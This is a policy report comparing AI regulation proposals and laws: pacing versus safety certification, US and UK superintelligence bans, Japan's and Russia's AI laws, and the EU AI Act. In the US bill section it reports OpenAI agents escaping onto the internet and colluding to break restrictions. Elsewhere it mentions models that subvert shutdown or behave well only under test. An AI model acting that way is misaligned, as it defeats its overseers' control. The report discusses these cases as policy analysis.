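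Amodei had compared pacing to the safety car that slows a Formula One race without stopping it. Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, replied in The Guardian. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on that article, recounts his argument. Russell thought the comparison was wrong because it makes safety depend on how much time the slowdown allows. He wanted developers to prove a system safe before launching it, just as a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and a government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year.

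Amodei and Russell agree on more than this suggests. In his June essay, Amodei used aviation regulation as a model and called for governments to block or reverse unsafe releases. Russell acknowledged that the September essay would also require models to earn safety certificates as they reach certain levels of capability.

They differ on how much risk to accept. Russell wants the chance of losing control of superintelligent systems to be about one in 100 million a year, and says some company heads estimate the risk at one in ten or one in five. For comparison, Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives one in a million a year as the accepted risk of a nuclear meltdown.

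No developer could show by experience alone that a system meets Russell's figure. If a system runs for *n* years without an accident, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, so the proof would take some 300 million accident-free years. Aircraft engineers instead calculate risk from the known failure rates of parts. AI developers can't do this, because they train a model rather than design its parts one by one. A model too weak to escape anyone's control might still meet the standard. For much stronger systems, the standard would amount to a ban until the science improved, and Russell accepts that people may have to stop a technology that becomes too dangerous.

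Amodei's plan needs a rule for what happens if the extra year or two ends and nobody has solved the safety problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The essay proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Starting a slowdown is easier than proving safety, but only a standard that can stop a release deals with the case in which the research fails.

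### Building state capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate before deciding how strictly to do so. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it. They also assume that it will eventually need some regulation and that competent institutions take a long time to build. If they are right, a government that waited for certainty would lack both the staff and the information to act.

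They reject relying on markets, which handle dangers to national security badly because companies do not pay for most of the harm. They also reject strict precautionary rules, which may push development to countries with less oversight, and argue that regulators cannot work out what to regulate from a general call for caution. Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, secure sharing of information with allies, security standards for model weights, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the ability to test models before release. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and companies very little.

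This improves on waiting, which leaves a government no better prepared when the evidence arrives. It also suits people who disagree about the danger, since governments need officials who understand the models whether regulation is light or strict. But some of the measures are binding rules. Mandatory testing could delay a product, so the burden may be heavier than Winter and Bullock expect. Their objection to precaution is also weaker against a proposal such as Anthropic's, which names four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

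The difficult choice is whether to give a government the legal power to stop a release. Without it, a government can employ experts for years and still be unable to block a release when they find something alarming. Legislators could grant this power in advance, limited to severe, specified risks and subject to court review. The government could then intervene if necessary, but legislators would have to make the political decision that keeping options open is partly meant to postpone.

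### Incumbents and China

Critics suspect frontier companies of asking for rules that protect their own position. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls Amodei's proposed slowdown a "moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects most to letting the industry regulate itself.

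High thresholds, like the one in New York's law, address part of this concern. However, a Lawfare article reports that start-ups dispute that a $500 million revenue threshold frees them from extra burdens. The rules could also hurt a challenger that has just crossed the threshold, since it would have the same duties as its richest rivals but fewer staff to meet them. Lawmakers could help by phasing in duties and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

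The suspicion is a better reason to have public rules than to have none. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and competition law has sound reasons for limiting agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A statute at least makes the terms public and lets legislators decide who enforces them. OpenAI accepts in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI.

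The other main objection is that legal limits on AI would weaken the United States and help China. US President Donald Trump made this argument during the September dispute, InternetUA reports. How far it is true depends on the rule. Security duties protect the American lead by making it harder for China to steal models. Publishing a safety framework takes little time away from training. Waiting for a certificate could let China catch up if the wait were longer than the American lead and China did not slow down too.

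Amodei would therefore combine a slowdown with continued export controls on chips and safety talks with China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although its authors had earlier proposed international agreement first. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the US and Chinese governments use their existing dialogue to write guidelines for automated AI research and prepare ways to verify compliance. Until such checks exist, the China objection is a serious argument against long delays to training or release, but a much weaker one against audits, incident reports and better security for model weights.

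## The case for banning superintelligence while allowing applied AI

Russell would let a developer launch any system it could prove safe. Other campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence. They expect such a system to escape human control and doubt that anyone could undo the mistake. Many also want more AI in science and medicine, so they try to draft bans that stop the most powerful general systems but allow specialised tools.

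### Aguirre's proposal and the 2025 statement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates work that governments must prohibit from work that they must manage. The prohibited work is chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, for which Aguirre wants definitions as precise as possible. The managed work includes general systems like today's, where grey areas are unavoidable and strong institutions matter more.

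Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He judges AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can do only one job. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may outperform any biologist at that task, but it isn't autonomous and can't do anything else. Aguirre would encourage tools like these. He sees the danger in systems that are strong in all three respects, and would make rules and liability stricter as a system approaches that combination.

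The outright ban would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 of the chips described earlier would together reach the second limit, and at that speed they would reach the training limit in about four months.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, without proposing a numerical threshold. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement did not specify who would decide when both conditions were met.

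Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that had the support of more than 100 British lawmakers by December 2025, California Insider reports. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". ControlAI drafts national bans for legislators to introduce, and treats each as a first step towards an international agreement.

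### The American and British bills

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their case rests partly on recent accidents. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and the sponsors want to make such promises enforceable.

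According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that covered systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

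The British bill comes from ControlAI, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The draft does not mention human performance. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same definition from the bill as introduced.

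ControlAI's draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor". Ministers would have to monitor computing power and require developers to take precautions against improving four skills: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The draft bans automated AI research entirely. A developer could commit the main offence recklessly as well as intentionally, and could not cite the benefits it had hoped for or a voluntary safety code as a defence.

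| | US bill | UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| Interim pause | Stops work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | No general pause; ministers could halt particular work for renewable periods of up to six months |
| Regulator | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Home Secretary, who could delegate enforcement |
| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | Dissolution | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
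| Existing superintelligence | Department supervises its destruction | Court orders its destruction after a conviction |
| Other countries | Seek agreements and use export controls | Seek a worldwide ban |

The American pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could prolong the pause indirectly, because a department without enough money might never be fully staffed. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

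Neither bill is likely to become law soon. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the American bill, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In Britain, bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's help. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government does not consider this one the "right approach". Ministers are exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

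### Defining the crime before the disaster

A court could not be certain that a system was able to defeat the army and the police until the system had done so, and by then the court might be unable to enforce its judgment. Until then, prosecutors would have to rely on tests and predictions. Repeated escapes from sealed test environments would be strong evidence. But experts disagree about the dangers of much weaker systems, and a model may behave well only while people are testing it, so a jury would struggle to find the system's ability proved beyond reasonable doubt.

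Lawmakers can avoid this problem by banning inputs, since an inspector can count chips and the hours they run. But compute only roughly indicates danger. A company could exceed a compute limit with a huge model that only translates speech, or stay below it with small models that are dangerous when they work together. Raising or lowering the limit would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

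ControlAI's precursor skills are a compromise between these approaches. Evaluators can test today whether a model breaks into computers, without having to predict whether it could overthrow a government. But earlier warning signs are more likely to appear in ordinary products.

Lawmakers have not settled on a definition either. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, refers to long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment about systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A model could meet one of these definitions but not the other.

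This uncertainty matters more in criminal law than in a reporting rule. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. Even if the law survived, researchers risking 20 years in prison would avoid a lot of lawful work that was close to what it prohibits. ControlAI's draft reduces this danger a little by protecting people who could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to and who took all reasonable precautions. It would also let companies that had taken specified precautions report accidents with less fear of prosecution.

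### A frontier model sold as a coding assistant

Suppose a company trains a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it to software firms as a coding assistant. The model writes and tests programs for hours without supervision. Calling it a tool for programmers would make no difference under either bill, because both apply based on what a system can do.

The American pause clearly applies, since the model took 30 times the threshold. The company would have to stop developing it, even if the model passed every safety test. It could probably keep selling the existing version for now, because the sponsors' summary describes a pause in development.

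It is much harder to say whether the permanent ban applies. The assistant can also draft contracts and solve physics problems, and it may do better than an average adult at most such tasks, though leading specialists would beat it more often than an average adult would. The answer therefore depends on which humans the court compares the assistant with and how it divides mental work into "domains".

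Commentators disagree about whether the ban would cover existing products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement supports this reading because it lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned, while under their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of that ability.

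The software writer Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no model on sale meets the definition, because even the best fail at tasks that a competent intern can do. That evidence does not settle the matter, because a system can beat people at most tasks and still fail at some easy ones.

Under the British draft, prosecutors would have trouble proving that the assistant could neutralise the police or the army. Its programming skill would be a bigger problem for the company, because a model that is good at finding flaws in code to repair them can often use the same flaws to break in. Breaking into computers without meaningful human direction is one of the four precursor skills. If the next version became materially better at it, the law would presume a substantial risk that the company was helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show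 that a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

Customers could be at risk too. Suppose a hospital's data team asks the assistant to build a small model that forecasts demand for beds, and leaves it overnight to choose the method, train the model and test it. The draft's definition of automated AI research includes designing, training and testing AI systems of any size when no person has approved the methods before each important stage. The hospital could argue that a bed forecast does not bring superintelligence any closer, and a court might agree, because the draft restricts accelerants on the ground that they make superintelligence significantly more likely. But the maximum penalty is life imprisonment, so few hospitals would want to rely on that argument.

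Sponsors who want to protect applied AI could exempt small models from the research ban, specify which humans a system is compared with, and list the tests that count. They could also require the regulator to rule on a system before prosecutors could charge anyone. With those changes, the ban would work much like the licensing schemes in the previous section, except that one class of system could never get a licence.

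### Verification, foreign developers and lost benefits

Critics doubt that a government could detect a secret project. Aguirre replies that the most capable AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Manufacturers could also build controls into the chips, much as phone makers already make stolen phones useless. A chip could confirm its location, connect only to approved chips so that nobody could assemble a huge cluster, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission.

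ControlAI's draft relies on records and inspections. Large suppliers of computing power would record who bought it, how much and, as far as the supplier knew, why. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system. They could also forbid the company to watch the test or keep a copy of it, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass.

These measures should work well against a company that needs a giant data centre. They would fail if researchers found a route to superintelligence that needs little computing power. Belfield admits that his licensing plan has the same weakness. Chips made before the new rules might also lack the controls, so governments would have to find them.

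A national ban cannot stop foreign developers. Aguirre accepts that a company can usually escape one by moving, and the British draft exempts work done wholly abroad. Both bills therefore tell their governments to seek international agreements. Sobel, writing in PoliticsHome, argues that other countries have a selfish reason to join, because superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" that would endanger even the country that built it.

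The argument persuades only governments that expect to lose control of a superintelligence. If a government values a superintelligence that it controls at 100 and the loss of control at minus 1,000, building one is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping control is above about 91%. A government that agrees with Sobel would sign a treaty, while one whose engineers promised a 95% chance of keeping control would want to build. Choosing not to build gives a government little protection if a rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it. Advocates of a ban therefore need reliable inspections and broad agreement about the danger, and the agreement may be harder to get.

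Supporters of a ban point to earlier successes. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026 on a possible moratorium, a speaker quoted by Westminster Brief noted that over 98% of the world's countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The speaker also cited the 14-day limit on research with human embryos, which Mary Warnock's committee proposed well before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. The embryo rule is a good precedent for acting early, but it works partly because 14 days is easy to measure, and nobody has found an equally simple limit for superintelligence.

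The remaining objection is that a ban would sacrifice cures and discoveries. Sobel answered in Parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" and that superintelligence is different because people could not use it as a tool. This answer is convincing for specialised systems, such as the protein program, but less so for the American pause, because many applied products run on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP and the pause would delay better models.

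A permanent ban would also give up any benefits a safe superintelligence could bring. The 2025 statement addresses this better than the American bill because its prohibition would end once the public wanted the technology and scientists agreed it was safe. Under the bill, Congress would have to pass a new law to lift the ban.

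## Laws written mainly to promote AI in Japan and Russia

Japan and Russia wrote their first AI laws mainly to promote the technology, reasoning that a country gains most by using AI widely. Japan's parliament passed its law on 28 May 2025, and Russia's president signed Law No. 243-FZ in July 2026. Neither law requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities. The Japanese government now plans binding safety duties for the most capable models. In Russia, developers accept the main duties as conditions of state support.

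### Japan's 2025 Act

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) aims to promote AI "comprehensively and systematically" to improve citizens' lives and the economy. It defines AI as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. This definition covers spam filters and frontier models alike, and the Act has no threshold for compute or capability.

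Most of the 28 articles set out what the state must do. The national government must support research, open computing facilities and datasets to researchers and companies, train specialists and use AI in its own offices. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) notes that only Article 7 really addresses companies. Under that article, anyone who develops, sells or uses AI in business should try to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with government measures. Citizens should also take an interest in AI and cooperate.

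The Act attaches no penalty to any of these duties. The government's main power over companies comes from Article 16, which requires officials to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish the name of an offending company. Being named could embarrass a company with many Japanese customers, but it can't force the company to hand over documents.

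Guidelines supply the detail that the Act lacks. The government adopted one set in December 2025 under Article 13 and updated its separate guidelines for AI businesses in March 2026. Companies have practical reasons to follow both, but neither is legally binding.

The Act also created the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters. The Prime Minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member. The headquarters drafts a national AI plan, called the basic plan, which the cabinet then adopts. It can request documents and explanations from ministries and local governments. This arrangement may help Japan avoid the problem Mittelsteadt described in the United States, where most agencies ignored an order to identify their powers over AI.

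### What Japan added in 2026

Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI basic plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it with a second, dated 14 July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) repeats the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It concentrates on two kinds of applied AI: "vertical AI", which serves a particular industry or public service, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The government expects them to ease labour shortages, and hopes that factories and offices using AI will produce data for building better systems.

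The plan offers subsidies to small businesses, more data centres and a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. The government has also given 180,000 of its employees access to a generative AI service called GENAI.

Four days earlier, the Diet had loosened the rules on personal data, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reports. According to the second basic plan, a company may now give personal data to another company without the consent of the people concerned, if the recipient uses it only to develop AI or for similar work that counts as compiling statistics. For example, a supermarket could give purchase histories to a firm training a model to forecast demand. Companies that break the conditions face penalties.

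The second plan also covers frontier models. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when it warned of growing cyberattacks. In the plan, the government promises more staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, and early tests of frontier models for national security threats. It also plans to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government computer systems. These measures put no duties on developers, but the government committed in the plan to reviewing the Act.

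### The draft duties for advanced models

A working group at the Cabinet Office began that review on 28 October 2026. It found that voluntary cooperation had already failed in some cases. Its outline of 18 November records that some companies had refused to take part in Article 16 inquiries, according to the Japanese news report *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The outline does not name the companies, so they may not have been frontier developers.

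The group's members saw other gaps in the Act. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports their concern that Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been harmed. It is unclear whether officials could use it to demand a report when harm is only likely. They also pointed out that Japan's sector laws mostly cover the use of AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

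Officials then divided AI into highly capable systems and all others, and divided risks into a specified set and all others. They found a strong need for binding law in only one of the four resulting combinations, the specified risks of highly capable AI. These risks are misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the rest.

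The November outline would require providers of such AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand further information, recommend changes and issue orders. Foreign companies would have the same duties if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. The group would consider exempting specialised systems that pose little risk by design. It was also wary of imposing the provider's duties on companies that build a regulated model into their own products. In the triage example, the law would therefore mainly concern the developer of the underlying model, while the hospital would remain under existing health and privacy law.

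The outline calls its penalties "indirect". If a provider released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a virus, the government could not fine the provider for that omission alone. It could seek a penalty only if the provider then refused a request for information or an instruction to act. This is lenient toward companies that make honest mistakes, but the threat of a penalty is weakest before officials know about a problem, which is when a developer decides how much testing to do. At the first meeting, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties.

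Companies disagreed about how much to regulate. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers, including a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a model, and wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if the rules did not apply to foreign ones.

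On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. The maximum fine is lower than California's $1 million and far below the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. A frontier developer could easily pay it, so the law's effect would depend more on the prison terms and on what officials may order a company to do.

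At the start of December 2026, Japan had no binding duties aimed at frontier developers, because the government had yet to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet. The working group also had not decided how capable a system must be for the duties to apply. Some members doubted that compute alone was a sufficient measure, because they expected capable models to need less of it.

The working group considered it wrong to regulate AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting both. Japan is therefore adding rules for frontier AI to a promotional law it intends to keep. Its experience so far is some evidence against relying on voluntary cooperation for severe risks, because the government lacked information it thought it needed, but not against the promotional parts of the Act.

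### How Russia cut its stricter draft

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development first drafted a bill to regulate the whole AI market. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists provisions that were later removed, including a ban on cross-border AI services, a category of "trusted" models and rules on liability for harm caused by AI. A presidential council on civil law had objected that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, and businesses had also complained. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had dropped limits on the data developers could use for training.

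The June version went further, cutting mandatory labels on AI-generated content and leaving liability and data centres to later regulations, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Its new title referred to "supporting" AI instead of regulating it. Butaeva (2026), a legal scholar writing in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, counts eight substantial articles removed in the redrafting. Butaeva believes that legislators hurried because the industry wanted no delay, and that the result sets out the position of developers but hardly mentions owners and users.

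The government submitted the bill to the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Russia*, 2026). Deputies passed it in all three readings within two days, finishing on 8 July (CNews, 2026). The law appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026).

### Large foundation models and state support

Law No. 243-FZ covers "large foundation models". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that such a model must perform intellectual tasks at or above human level, have at least one billion parameters, suit many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. The law does not cover narrow systems, such as those that recommend products on a website.

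The size test excludes very few general-purpose models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes and can run on a phone. Denuo notes that businesses now use models with three billion parameters or more. The law therefore has a model-based trigger but does not distinguish frontier models from much weaker ones.

The law centres on two special categories, sovereign and national models. For both, the Russian state or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than half of the votes in the developer. The developer must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government has yet to set the procedure for checking this.

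A sovereign model must be the developer's own work at every stage, and the developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training. A national model may include foreign components if they have an open-source licence, so a Russian company could build one on China's Qwen or DeepSeek, provided it controlled the essential features.

Qualifying developers can receive state support and train on data from certain government information systems. They may also train on copyrighted works without the owners' permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly accessible. Denuo expects them to pay nothing for this. The law on personal data still applies.

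The government may also create a market for these models by requiring state bodies and other sensitive sectors to use only them. A hospital already using a foreign model on 1 March 2027 could keep using it until 1 September 2032, but only if the model processed and stored data in Russia.

The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on sovereign and national models, developers' duties, labels and copyrighted training data take effect on 1 March 2027.

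### Grigorenko's statement and the duties in the law

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko defended the bill on 7 July, the day before it passed. He told the broadcaster Vesti that it "contains no restrictions, no bans", according to Kashevarova's *Григоренко объяснил, зачем в России принимают закон об ИИ* (2026). He called it a framework for later regulation and said the state had to define which models were Russian before it could support their developers.

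From March 2027, the law requires developers of sovereign and national models to secure them, set operating rules and keep documentation that lets others assess the models' safety. Anyone who provides a large foundation model must tell users who owns the results. Both these providers and platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let users mark audio and video as AI-generated.

Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes the labels as mandatory. The law firms' more detailed accounts show that platforms must offer the option to label, which users may decline.

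Grigorenko's description best fits the duties on developers, which a company can avoid by not seeking special status. It does not fit the duties on platforms and providers, which apply whether or not they want state support. The power to reserve sectors for Russian models is also a restriction in effect. The law does not ban foreign models outright, but a foreign developer could lose its customers in those sectors without breaking any rule.

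Enforcement is still weak. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) says that companies can be liable for violations but that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties. In October the Ministry of Digital Development was preparing six decrees to fill in the details.

### The October draft on safe use

Experts published a separate Russian draft law, "On the Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems", that month. Bobrov's *Закон для нейросети* (2026), in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes proposals to give producers and operators further duties and to divide responsibility when AI makes mistakes. The draft would create a register of trusted AI systems, similar to the category the government had dropped. People could refuse to deal with AI in certain cases, and a human would have to review significant decisions. The draft had no legal force as of mid-October.

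Industry figures told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that such rules could quickly become outdated. Valentin Malykh, who leads language-model development at MWS AI, said that leading models now appear every week, while a bill took about half a year on average in the previous Duma. Law 243-FZ took 13 days, so the Duma can act quickly when the government wants it to, but it then has less time to examine the text. The investor Denis Astafyev wanted strict checks for AI in medicine but not for a program that makes greeting cards. His example supports rules based on how AI is used, and most of the draft's reported protections are based on use.

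### Existing law and catastrophic risks

| | Japan's 2025 Act | Japan's draft amendment | Russia's Law 243-FZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI | Highly capable AI services used in Japan | Multi-purpose models with at least one billion parameters |
| Main duties on companies | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures, report serious harm, obey orders | Security and documentation for models with special status; user notices and labelling tools |
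| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying officials | None set yet |
| Loss of control and catastrophic misuse | No specific duties | Main purpose | No specific duties |

Japan and Russia both leave most harm from applied AI to existing law. Japan's working group chose this approach after reviewing which risks existing law already covered. Russia removed its liability rules after objections and postponed the question. If a Russian hospital's AI system produces a wrong assessment of a patient, general law determines whether the developer, the company that adapted the model or the hospital pays.

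Japan's 2025 Act mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement among the dangers of AI, but not loss of control. The planned amendment would address loss of control directly. A Kyodo report relayed in Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) lists AI escaping control among the threats the bill is meant to counter.

Russia's law lists the security of people, society and the state among its aims, but none of the three law firms' summaries mentions a duty to test whether a model could help build a weapon or resist human control. The check on traditional values may influence what a model tells its users, but a model that gives approved answers can still be dangerous. Russian ownership does not remove this danger, since a company can lose control of a model that runs entirely in domestic data centres. Butaeva notes that the president and the government may issue further rules for defence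 and public safety, so Russia could regulate such risks later without rewriting the law.

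## One statute for both purposes in the European Union and South Korea

The EU and South Korea each have a single statute that already covers both applied AI and the most capable models, while Japan plans to add duties for frontier developers to a law it wrote to promote AI. The EU's AI Act is mostly safety rules, with some help for small firms. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines lighter rules with a programme to build a national AI industry.

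### The layers of the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices and puts heavy duties on high-risk uses. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. Transparency rules cover some other systems, including those that generate images or text. A separate chapter applies to general-purpose models regardless of use, and adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk.

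Under the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a systemic risk comes specifically from the abilities of the most capable models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because the model reaches many people or could harm public health, security or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

The table shows when each layer applies. The maximum fines come from Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an annotated copy of the text. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts.

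| Layer | Trigger | Duties apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | What the system does | 2 February 2025; two new bans from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Intended purpose | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Role in the product's safety | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
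| Transparency | Contact with people or AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Range of tasks | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Models with systemic risk | High capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |

A frontier developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for neglecting a catastrophic risk. The same company could pay up to €1.4 billion for selling a banned product, such as an app for making fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission must consider how serious a breach is when it fines a model developer, but the maximum fine does not rise with the scale of the possible disaster.

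According to the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the Commission can change the compute threshold itself as algorithms and chips improve. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which is much faster than passing a new law.

### One developer's duties from testing to security

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to customers in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Training the model took five times the threshold amount of compute, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the four extra duties in Article 55.

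The company must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes conducting adversarial testing and documenting the results. Testers might find, for example, that the model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network.

The company must then assess and reduce that risk. It might train the model to refuse such requests, watch customers' accounts for attacks, or offer the riskiest abilities only to security firms it has vetted. The duty covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it. Article 55 sets no maximum level of remaining risk, so the company is the first to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

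The company must also protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, since locks on a data centre won't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a laptop. If a serious incident happens, the company must report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, and describe possible ways to correct the problem.

The company does not need permission to release the model, so the Act is less strict than the licensing plan Belfield proposed. The Act relies on the Commission to intervene if the company's precautions are inadequate.

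### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail that Article 55 leaves out about state-of-the-art testing. According to SAIG, a website on AI compliance, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Under that chapter, developers are expected to report test results for a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to draw out everything it can do.

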